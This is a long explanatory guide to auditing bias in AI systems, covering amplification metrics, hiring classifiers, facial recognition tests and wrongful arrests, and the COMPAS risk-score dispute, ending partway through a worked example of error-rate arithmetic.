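The sum includes only pairs where the group has more than an even share of the activity in the training data, or a score above 0.5 when there are two groups. Amplification averaged 0.050 for activities and 0.036 in a second task, labelling objects. For activities with a training score above 0.7 for one sex, the average was higher, at 0.072. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep each ratio close to its training value, which cut amplification by more than 40 per cent in both tasks with almost no loss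 of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in the formula. The most serious for hiring appears when one group is much larger than the other. If their counts are read as job applications, recruiters shortlisted 30 of 90 men (33 per cent) and 20 of 30 women (67 per cent). Women were more likely to be shortlisted, but men make up 60 per cent of the shortlist, so the formula measures a bias towards men. If a model then shortlists every woman and no man, the bias towards women is as large as it can be, but the formula gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, an apparent reduction in bias.

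The formula also uses only the figure for the group with the larger share, so it can score similar errors very differently. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women were shortlisted. A model that rejects all the women and is right about the men scores 0.2, while one that accepts all the men and is right about the women scores only 0.033. Each model makes ten errors in the direction of the old bias.

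Finally, the formula does not separate errors in predicting a person's sex from errors in predicting the task, which here is whether a keyboard is present. Men were 70 per cent of the people shown with keyboards in the photographs, and 83 per cent in the predictions. This increase arose because the model labelled too many people with keyboards as men. It predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men. Overall, it labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when 71.2 per cent were. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for predicting sex so that the predicted share of men matched the true share, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

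Their replacement, the directional measure, keeps the two kinds of error apart. An employer normally has the applicant's sex on record and only predicts the decision, so the relevant version starts from the group:

Δ = P(model selects | group) − P(selected in the data | group)

To compute the measure, the auditor reverses the sign of Δ for each group that the data disfavours, then averages the values for all groups. In the proxy-for-sex example, Δ is 100 − 30 = +70 points for men and 0 − 20 = −20 points for women. Reversing the sign for women gives +20, so the average is 45 points. The average is 5 points with the skills test and zero with the lottery.

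With two groups and one decision, this measure is always half the change in the gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on software that grades the work of pupils who are learning English, uses the full change, which is the model's gap minus the gap in the data. Auditors who compare two reports should check which version each one uses, because the second gives a number twice as large for the same change.

*BRIDGE the Gap* also breaks the change down into errors, which helps find the cause. Amplification arises when the favoured group gets more of the undeserved high scores and the other group gets more of the undeserved low ones. In the shortlisting example, measured against the recruiters' decisions, the rule wrongly accepts 70 of 100 men and wrongly rejects 20 of 100 women, which adds up to the 90-point increase. Errors can also cancel out. The lottery wrongly accepts about 21 of 100 men and wrongly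 rejects about 21 other men, so it shows no amplification despite being wrong about 42 of them.

All these measures require data on which group each person belongs to. For photographs, that data is often unreliable. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that most group labels in image datasets record annotators' perceptions. Application forms are usually a better source, if the employer asked about group membership and applicants answered.

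The results also vary by chance. If recruiters really favour men by 10 points, a sample of 100 men and 100 women could easily show a gap between −2 and 22 points. Retraining adds more variation, because two runs of the same program can be equally accurate but differ in bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each and could not tell from the results which type amplified bias most. They also found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness gave no margin of error. An auditor who can't retrain a vendor's model can still resample the test cases and report the range of results.

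### What makes a model amplify

The most careful experiment on causes is *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022). They took standard datasets of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or negative class. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and could set the bias to any level by inverting more of the negative images than the positive ones. They trained a network to predict the class and measured whether inversion influenced its predictions more than the bias in the data warranted. They averaged most results over 20 versions.

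The networks consistently amplified the bias in the data, except when the data had no bias or was already as biased as it could be.

Amplification fell and then rose as the model's capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can learn, increased. Very limited networks amplified strongly, probably because they relied on inversion, the easiest clue. Amplification rose again in the largest networks, which could learn both the object and the group and used the group to become more confident. The setting that gave the best accuracy differed slightly from the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may miss an easy way to reduce amplification.

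Overconfidence, meaning that a model is right less often than its predicted probabilities imply, was only weakly related to amplification. The two rose together in high-capacity networks but moved in opposite directions in small ones. Beyond a certain training set size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also reduced it, but only because the networks learned accidents of the sample and never picked up the bias.

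The most useful finding for hiring is that bias amplification depends on whether the group or the class is easier to recognise. Hall and colleagues blended pictures so that one or the other stood out more. The networks dampened the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the class. The same pattern appeared during training, as the networks first relied on the easy group clue and amplified the bias heavily, then amplified it less as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and class, the networks dampened the bias early in training instead.

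Hiring probably meets the condition for amplification, because a first name or pronoun readily reveals sex, while suitability for a job is hard to judge from a résumé. But this is an inference from experiments on small networks, with two artificial groups and yes-or-no image labels, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for a résumé ranker.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support in *When majority rules, minority loses*, which analyses a training set where one group is larger and the groups' data vary by different amounts. They show that standard training can produce a model close to one that has learned only the majority's traits, and they derive a minimum amount of extra training needed to get beyond that point. If so, a developer who stops training when average accuracy looks good may stop before the model has learned enough about the minority.

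Subramonian and colleagues found that, in simplified models, longer training increased amplification when the model had more parameters than training cases and decreased it when it had fewer. Amplification could occur even with groups of equal size and no misleading correlations. Sometimes a joint model narrowed the gap in error between groups, as when they trained an image network on red and green digits and gave the green ones many more wrong labels. The cleaner red examples helped the network classify the green ones. Part of the disagreement with Hall and colleagues comes from the baseline, since Subramonian and colleagues measure gaps in error while Hall and colleagues measure gaps in predictions. No rule about model size or training time is reliable enough to replace measuring amplification, which a developer can do for each saved version of the model.

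Recent studies of image generators also link bias to a model's depth and settings. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small generator produced images in almost the same proportions as its training data, while deeper ones exaggerated the majority. The researchers attribute this to how abstract the deeper models' representations are, rather than to the number of parameters. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing only the sampling settings, which control how a finished model produces an image, changed the amount of bias. Much as with a hiring threshold, whoever operates the system can change these settings after the audit, so the auditor has to record them.

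For language models, the position paper *Position* (2026) argues that nobody has yet traced bias quantitatively from the data through every stage of training, each of which may amplify, preserve or dampen it. A developer who wants a certain share of women in the output cannot reliably get it by setting the same share in the training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that biases in these models are typically stronger than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. It also gives the example of language models preferring text written by language models, a bias that probably has no source in the data. An auditor who tests only for gaps already present in the records would miss such a bias.

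An employer who uses a general language model can't inspect its training data, so the practical baselines are the employer's own earlier decisions and later job outcomes. The employer can also run the résumé tests that auditors of hiring tools use.

### Biographies and occupations

The case closest to hiring that has published figures is occupation classification, which recruiting software has to do when it searches the web for people in a given line of work. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence of each, which stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

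The labels here are unusually good because they come from statements in the biographies rather than a recruiter's opinion. If the classifier treats male and female surgeons differently, the labels are probably not the cause.

Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur, correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones. For every 1,000 surgeons, it found about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women were only 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it correctly identified.

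De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the ratio of women to men among the people correctly identified equals the original ratio multiplied by the ratio of their recognition rates. The smaller group's share therefore falls whenever its recognition rate is also lower. It usually was lower, and the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and women's recognition rate minus men's was 0.85. Men's share fell in the same way in occupations dominated by women.

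The 11.6 per cent figure covers only people the classifier correctly identified as surgeons. A recruiter who searches for surgeons sees everyone the classifier labels a surgeon, including those it mislabels, and the share of women on that longer list could be higher or lower. The figures show that the software overlooks female surgeons more often than male ones, but an auditor would also need the false positives to measure the amplification in what the recruiter sees.

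The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation was still 0.74. A separate program could predict the person's sex from the remaining text 65.5 per cent of the time, and a more complex one 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" revealed the person's sex, and too many other words correlated slightly with sex to delete them all. Amazon's engineers had run into the same difficulty.

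In another test, the researchers removed names and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". The simplest classifier changed its prediction for 5.5 per cent of biographies, and one based on averaged word meanings changed it for 12.2 per cent. It reclassified some women from professor or physician to surgeon when their biographies used male pronouns.

These classifiers are very old by 2026 standards, and their percentages don't describe current products, but the arithmetic of the recognition rates still applies to any tool that finds or filters people. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated using each round's results as the next round's candidates, and the minority kept shrinking. That problem belongs with tests for feedback loops.

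### What a result of zero means

Critics object that reporting "no amplification" amounts to approving any unfairness already in the baseline. If recruiters shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women out of prejudice, a model that shortlists at the same rates scores zero for amplification. Hall and colleagues accept that, under their own measure, a model trained on data that favours one group must go on favouring it to score zero. Wang and Russakovsky mention the stronger view that in criminal justice such a model is "necessarily unfair", because it perpetuates the bias in its records.

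They also tested COMPAS and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold, although false positive rates differed widely by race at all realistic thresholds. They attributed the low amplification to the score's calibration by group, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. In the invented bail example, the score was perfectly calibrated, yet the gap grew from 18 points in rearrests to 30 points in flags. Plecko and Bareinboim compared white with non-white defendants at a threshold of 50 per cent and found that the threshold did add to the racial difference in COMPAS. The choice of groups, threshold and method can evidently change whether the same tool is found to amplify bias.

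The objection is right that zero amplification doesn't prove a tool is fair. The invented tool that flags exactly the people the police will arrest has no amplification relative to arrests, but its whole gap between groups is unjustified when measured against offences.

Still, the measure isolates what the model adds, which an audit needs to know. If the gap was already in the labels, the remedy is to find better labels or change the earlier decisions. If the model or its threshold produced the gap, the developer or employer can often fix it without changing the records, as Wang and Russakovsky did by moving one threshold. A finding of amplification is also useful when people disagree about whether past decisions were fair. An employer that believes its recruiters were fair cannot use that belief to defend a gap larger than the one they left. It would have to show that true outcomes justify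 the difference.

The auditor should therefore report the gap in the model's output alongside the change from each available baseline, with the threshold and the margin of error. For the pilot at the start, the auditor would write that the model recommends men twice as often as women, that this gap is 3 points smaller than the one in the interviewers' ratings and 5 points larger than the one in the recruiters' choices, and that the trial task results do not support any gap.

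## Auditing facial analysis

Facial software performs three different tasks, and each has its own errors. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, distinguish them as follows:

- Classification attaches a label to a face, such as a sex, an age or an emotion. The error that matters is a wrong label, for example when software rates a nervous applicant as hostile.
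- Verification decides whether two photos show the same person, as when an applicant takes a selfie to match a passport before an online test. A false non-match locks out the right person, and a false match lets in an impostor.
- Identification searches a database for the person in a photo. A miss leaves a suspect unnamed, and a false match gives the police a wrong lead.

Who is harmed by a false match also depends on how the police use facial recognition. If they search a database with a still from a security camera, the victim is someone whose photo is in the database and who may never have been near the crime. If cameras scan a street for people on a watchlist, the victim is usually a passer-by whom an officer then stops.

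A good result on one task is weak evidence that a system will do well on another, so an auditor should not accept a vendor's verification figures as proof that a database search is safe.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of facial software, tested only classification. It measured how often products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ got a person's sex wrong. The tests took place in the spring of 2017, so the figures are out of date, but auditors still copy the method.

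"Gender Shades" began with the photo collections that developers were using as tests. In one US government collection, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. A product could fail on all of these women and still be right for about 95 per cent of the people in the collection.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the typical skin colours in the three African and three Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range. The portraits were also public and fairly uniform in pose.

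Racial categories cover a wide range of skin colours and differ between countries, so the researchers labelled skin type instead. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Three people labelled the portraits and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because a skin type judged from a photo can easily be off by one. They inferred each politician's sex from name, title and appearance.

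The table gives the percentage of people whose sex each product got wrong.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's results show why the researchers split the results by sex and skin type together. Its system had an error rate of 10.7 per cent for women and 12.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. Neither figure shows that the system mislabelled about one in five darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned women.

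The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value. Its numbers fit better as the share of each group that the software misclassified, which is how most people have read them. An auditor who reuses the method should check which measure the numbers represent, because the two can differ a lot.

Poorer photos from the African parliaments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistent and the politicians varied widely in skin type. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody in the other groups, though the sample included only 91 lighter-skinned people.

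Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent. Public criticism therefore probably sped up the improvements, though the companies may also have tuned their products to the test set, which they could now obtain. Auditors can guard against that by keeping some test photos secret.

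Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching faces. It also said that the researchers had not tested the latest version of its software. In 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that its general face service would stop inferring sex, age and emotion.

Classifiers have improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups were both falling among the newest age-estimation programs in NIST's May 2026 results.

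### Faces in job interviews

An auditor can check software's estimates of age and sex against correct answers. When software scores an applicant's face for enthusiasm or conscientiousness, the auditor can compare the score only with someone's rating or a questionnaire, and so again has to ask what the label measures.

HireVue, a large American supplier of recorded video interviews, used to include facial movements in its scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, though it continued to score applicants' words. It said that the visual data added little predictive power to its analysis of those words. Any vendor can run the same comparison by fitting the model with and without the facial inputs. If accuracy barely changes, an employer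 that uses the facial inputs is accepting a risk of bias with almost no gain in accuracy.

Claims that faces reveal character have returned. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to estimate five personality traits from the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 business-school graduates. The estimates helped predict pay, seniority and job changes. But employers also react to looks, so a face could predict pay even if it revealed nothing about personality. A hiring tool built on that pattern would repeat earlier employers' prejudices about appearance.

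Auditors can easily test a facial analysis tool by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the score changes. In 2021 reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tried this on a personality tool from the company Retorio. The same person's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared behind her. If a tool fails this test, there is little point in calculating its selection rates. Employers in the European Union have another reason for caution because the AI Act has prohibited most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

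### Face matching in NIST's tests

The main public evidence on face matching comes from NIST, which runs vendors' algorithms on photos the vendors cannot see. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates differed much less.

NIST (2019) found that false positives in verification were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asians, which points to the training photos as a cause rather than any inherent difficulty in matching East Asian faces. Women also had more false positives than men.

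In searches of 1.6 million American police photos, African American women had the highest rate of false positives. Some algorithms did not show this difference, and NIST found that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Police forces buying software therefore don't usually have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, argued that the differences were tiny in absolute terms because only four of 116 algorithms tested on police photos had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group (SIA, 2020). But a false match rate normally counts errors per pair of photos. A rate of 1 per cent, which might be tolerable for a phone lock, would produce 16,000 false matches in a search of 1.6 million photos.

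Later versions are better. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a summary of group differences in verification, last updated in March 2025. British police use software from the German vendor Cognitec. The software's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 per cent in 2018 to 0.5 per cent in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. As the title suggests, the police did not have the 2024 version.

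### How a small rate becomes many wrong leads

Suppose the police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database. If 0.1 per cent of these searches return somebody, the police get 10 wrong leads. At 1 per cent they get 100. These are minimums, because one search can return several wrong people.

The rate per search depends on the size of the database, since each extra photo is another chance of a false match. If *f* is the false match rate for one pair of photos and *N* is the number of photos, then:

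share of searches with a false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The table assumes that *f* is one in ten million and that the comparisons are independent.

| Photos in database | Searches with a false match | Wrong leads in 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 950 |
| 19 million | 85% | 8,500 |

Real algorithms can deviate from this formula, but the direction of the effect is the same. A police force that merges its photos with those of neighbouring forces changes its error rate, even if its software stays the same.

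The police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold for the similarity score, but they then miss more of the people who are in the database. With no threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns a list of other people.

### Tests of police searches in Britain

British police can compare a suspect's photo with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, and run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software used in these searches. It used photos of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody photos with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

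The table converts their percentages into errors per 10,000 searches. Misses come from searches for people in the database, and wrong leads come from searches for people not in it.

| Threshold | Misses: everyone | Wrong leads: everyone | Wrong leads: white people | Wrong leads: Black people | Wrong leads: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
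| 0.80 | 100 | 270 | 4 | 550 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1,310 | 240 | 2,370 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 3,260 | 1,160 | 5,100 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person was over 100 times as likely to produce a wrong lead as a search for a white person. That ratio is very uncertain because the margin of error on the white figure is as large as the figure itself. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about four, but the gap grew from 546 to 3,940 wrong leads per 10,000 searches. An auditor can therefore make the lower threshold look fairer by reporting only the ratio, or much worse by reporting only the gap.

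False matches usually come from the same group as the person in the search photo, so who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated the results at 0.70 if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women, about 1 per cent of those arrested, would make up 9 per cent of the top false candidates, while white men, 69 per cent of those arrested, would make up 29 per cent. These shares could differ in practice because the test database was balanced and the real one is not.

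The proportion of wrong leads depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose the police run 20,000 searches at 0.80, and the wanted person is in the database in 2,000 of them. They get about 1,980 correct leads and 486 wrong ones, so about one lead in five is wrong. If all the searches were for Black women, nearly half the leads would be wrong. Police forces seldom know what proportion of their leads are wrong, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that a match is "99 per cent accurate".

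The Home Office said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances". It also said that at the setting the police used, the software found over 99 per cent of people who were in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the order the next month. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold seriously harmed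 investigations or mostly removed errors.

Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to ministers' answers reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it more than a year later and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

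The planned replacement did far better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software produced no false matches or misses for any group within a certain range of thresholds. False matches appeared below that range and misses above it, again with differences between groups. In its *Summary* (2025) of this test, the Home Office promises to consider the results when choosing the settings and to monitor the service in use.

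The volunteers included 60 Black women, so zero errors still leaves some doubt. When none of 60 people has a false match, the true share who would have one could still be as high as 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testing more women reduces this doubt more than taking several photos of each woman.

The laboratory has since tested software for live cameras. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked through real crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who pass the camera without being on the list. A day's crowd of 38,000 on Oxford Street would produce about seven false alerts, or 20 at a threshold of 50.

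At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women was 0.27 per cent, above the 0.1 per cent limit that police guidance suggests, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable. The software passed at the same threshold with a shorter watchlist of 1,800. It also passed with the longer watchlist at a threshold of 55, but that result was based on only seven false alerts involving three people, none of them white. The laboratory says this is too few to reveal a difference between groups.

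### What wrongful arrests can show

In the United States, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Several more cases became public in 2026. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that police in North Dakota had no evidence beyond the facial recognition match. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) investigates the arrest of a Jacksonville man. He lost $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter.

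In Kentucky, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on a match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the lawsuit, the detective's department allowed officers to use matches only as leads. British police have the same rule. An auditor should therefore check case files for corroborating evidence rather than assume that officers followed the written policy.

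These cases cannot provide an error rate. That would require the number of searches, the share of those searches that were for people not in the database, and every false match, including those officers rejected. The public learns of a wrongful arrest mainly when a lawyer or reporter takes an interest in the case of someone who has an alibi, so a dozen known cases could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

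Several of the first Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match were Black. This pattern doesn't show how much the software's errors differ by race. Biased software could produce it, but so could a database with a disproportionate number of Black people's photos, or officers who search for Black suspects more often.

A lack of known cases is equally weak evidence of safety. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody had counted the people officers questioned after a false match. The country's elected police commissioners saw no evidence of harm to any individual, which APCC (2025) attributed to luck more than design.

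### Whether better algorithms settle the matter

Defenders of the technology reply that the best current algorithms show only small differences between groups, and NIST's results and the British test of the replacement software support this claim. Critics are wrong to quote error rates from 2018 or 2019 as current. But a test result applies to one version of the software, with a particular set of photos, threshold and database size, all of which can differ in use.

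Police forces often run old versions of facial recognition algorithms. In slides with results up to 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST shows large and lasting gains in accuracy but lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk. Biometric Update reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without updating it.

Photos used in investigations are usually worse than those used in tests. The British volunteers' faces were in focus and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while the police search with stills from security cameras, doorbells and dashboards. The laboratory warns that poorer photos can shift the scores, so a threshold that worked perfectly in the test may not work as well in an investigation. Even in the live test, on bright days, the share of people correctly recognised ranged from 84 to 93 per cent across deployments.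 That range is slightly wider than the range across groups split by both ethnicity and sex, which was 86 to 94 per cent.

The size of the database may matter most. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software gave wrong leads in 0.2 per cent of searches of a database of 180,000 photos. The national database is about 105 times larger. If errors grew according to the formula above, about one search in five for an absent person would produce a wrong lead. The real figure could be much higher or lower because the mix of people differs, and a test on 180,000 photos cannot determine it.

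An auditor can test the system under conditions closer to police use by rerunning past searches in which other evidence later identified the person, using the full database and the threshold officers use. The sample has to include people who were not in the database, or it will contain no false positives of the kind that lead to wrongful arrests. The auditor then counts wrong leads and misses for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and records the software version and the number of photos. Without the threshold, which the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose when Wilding and Boffey asked, outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results applies.

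Some opponents of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which an audit of errors cannot address. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate.

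## Auditing criminal risk scores

A risk score is a forecast, so its auditor has to follow people for months or years, whereas the police can often find out within days that a face match was wrong. The auditor can also only follow people who are free to commit another offence. In the best-known audit of this kind, published in 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, tested COMPAS, a score that Northpointe (now Equivant) supplied to Broward County, Florida. The dispute that followed produced much of the theory that auditors of risk scores now use.

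### How ProPublica built its data

*Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) opens with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3. Only Prater later committed another crime. A pair like this shows that the score can be badly wrong, but any imperfect score will produce some such pairs, so the case for bias depends on how often these errors occur among Black and white defendants.

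ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained those counts:

1. They chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial.
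2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. Jail and prison records showed when each person was in custody.
3. They counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, the period that Northpointe's own guide gave for the score. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing court and charges for older crimes did not count.
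4. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high as flagged, because the guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both.

For race, the reporters used the sheriff's classifications. The final comparison had these counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
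| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. The false positive rate was 44.9 per cent for Black defendants and 23.5 per cent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28.0 and 47.7 per cent respectively. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times that for white defendants.

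ProPublica also compared defendants of similar age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences, and took account of whether they were later rearrested. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score. The comparison left out most of the answers on the COMPAS questionnaire, so it can't show what caused the difference.

### The vendor's reply and an error in the data

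Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Of the defendants flagged, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, so a flag meant about the same risk in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that the positive predictive values were similar at ProPublica's threshold and at higher ones, and that the score was roughly calibrated by race. The gaps in error rates also persisted at higher thresholds, so ProPublica's low threshold did not create them.

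The reply holds less well for low scores. Among defendants COMPAS labelled low risk, 35 per cent of those who were Black and 29 per cent of those who were white were rearrested. Measured by rearrest, the label slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, although arrest is an imperfect measure of offending.

The COMPAS risk scores used in Broward County were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it. An auditor who tests calibration only by race would miss this difference between the sexes.

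Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake that both sides had overlooked. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders to the file and raised the overall base rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

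| Per cent | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 | 39 | 43 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 44.9 | 23.5 | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 48.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 63 | 59 | 55 | 49 |

The false positive rate doesn't change because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and the mistake did not affect them. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 extra people had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. Positive predictive value falls because removing the extra people removes correct flags but no incorrect ones.

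ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe used the same faulty file in its reply, and its finding is a little weaker once the file is corrected, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6. An auditor can catch this kind of error as Barenstein did, by plotting the number of people with and without the outcome against the date they were scored. If the score dates for one group stop at the follow-up limit and those for the other continue, the file is wrong.

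### Why both sides could be right

The dispute results from arithmetic that applies to any score. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and PPV its positive predictive value.

The people whom the score flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. The false positive rate counts them as a share of those without the outcome, who make up 1 − p, so:

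FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a flag is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, and the score misses 40 per cent of the people who will be rearrested.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Not rearrested | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

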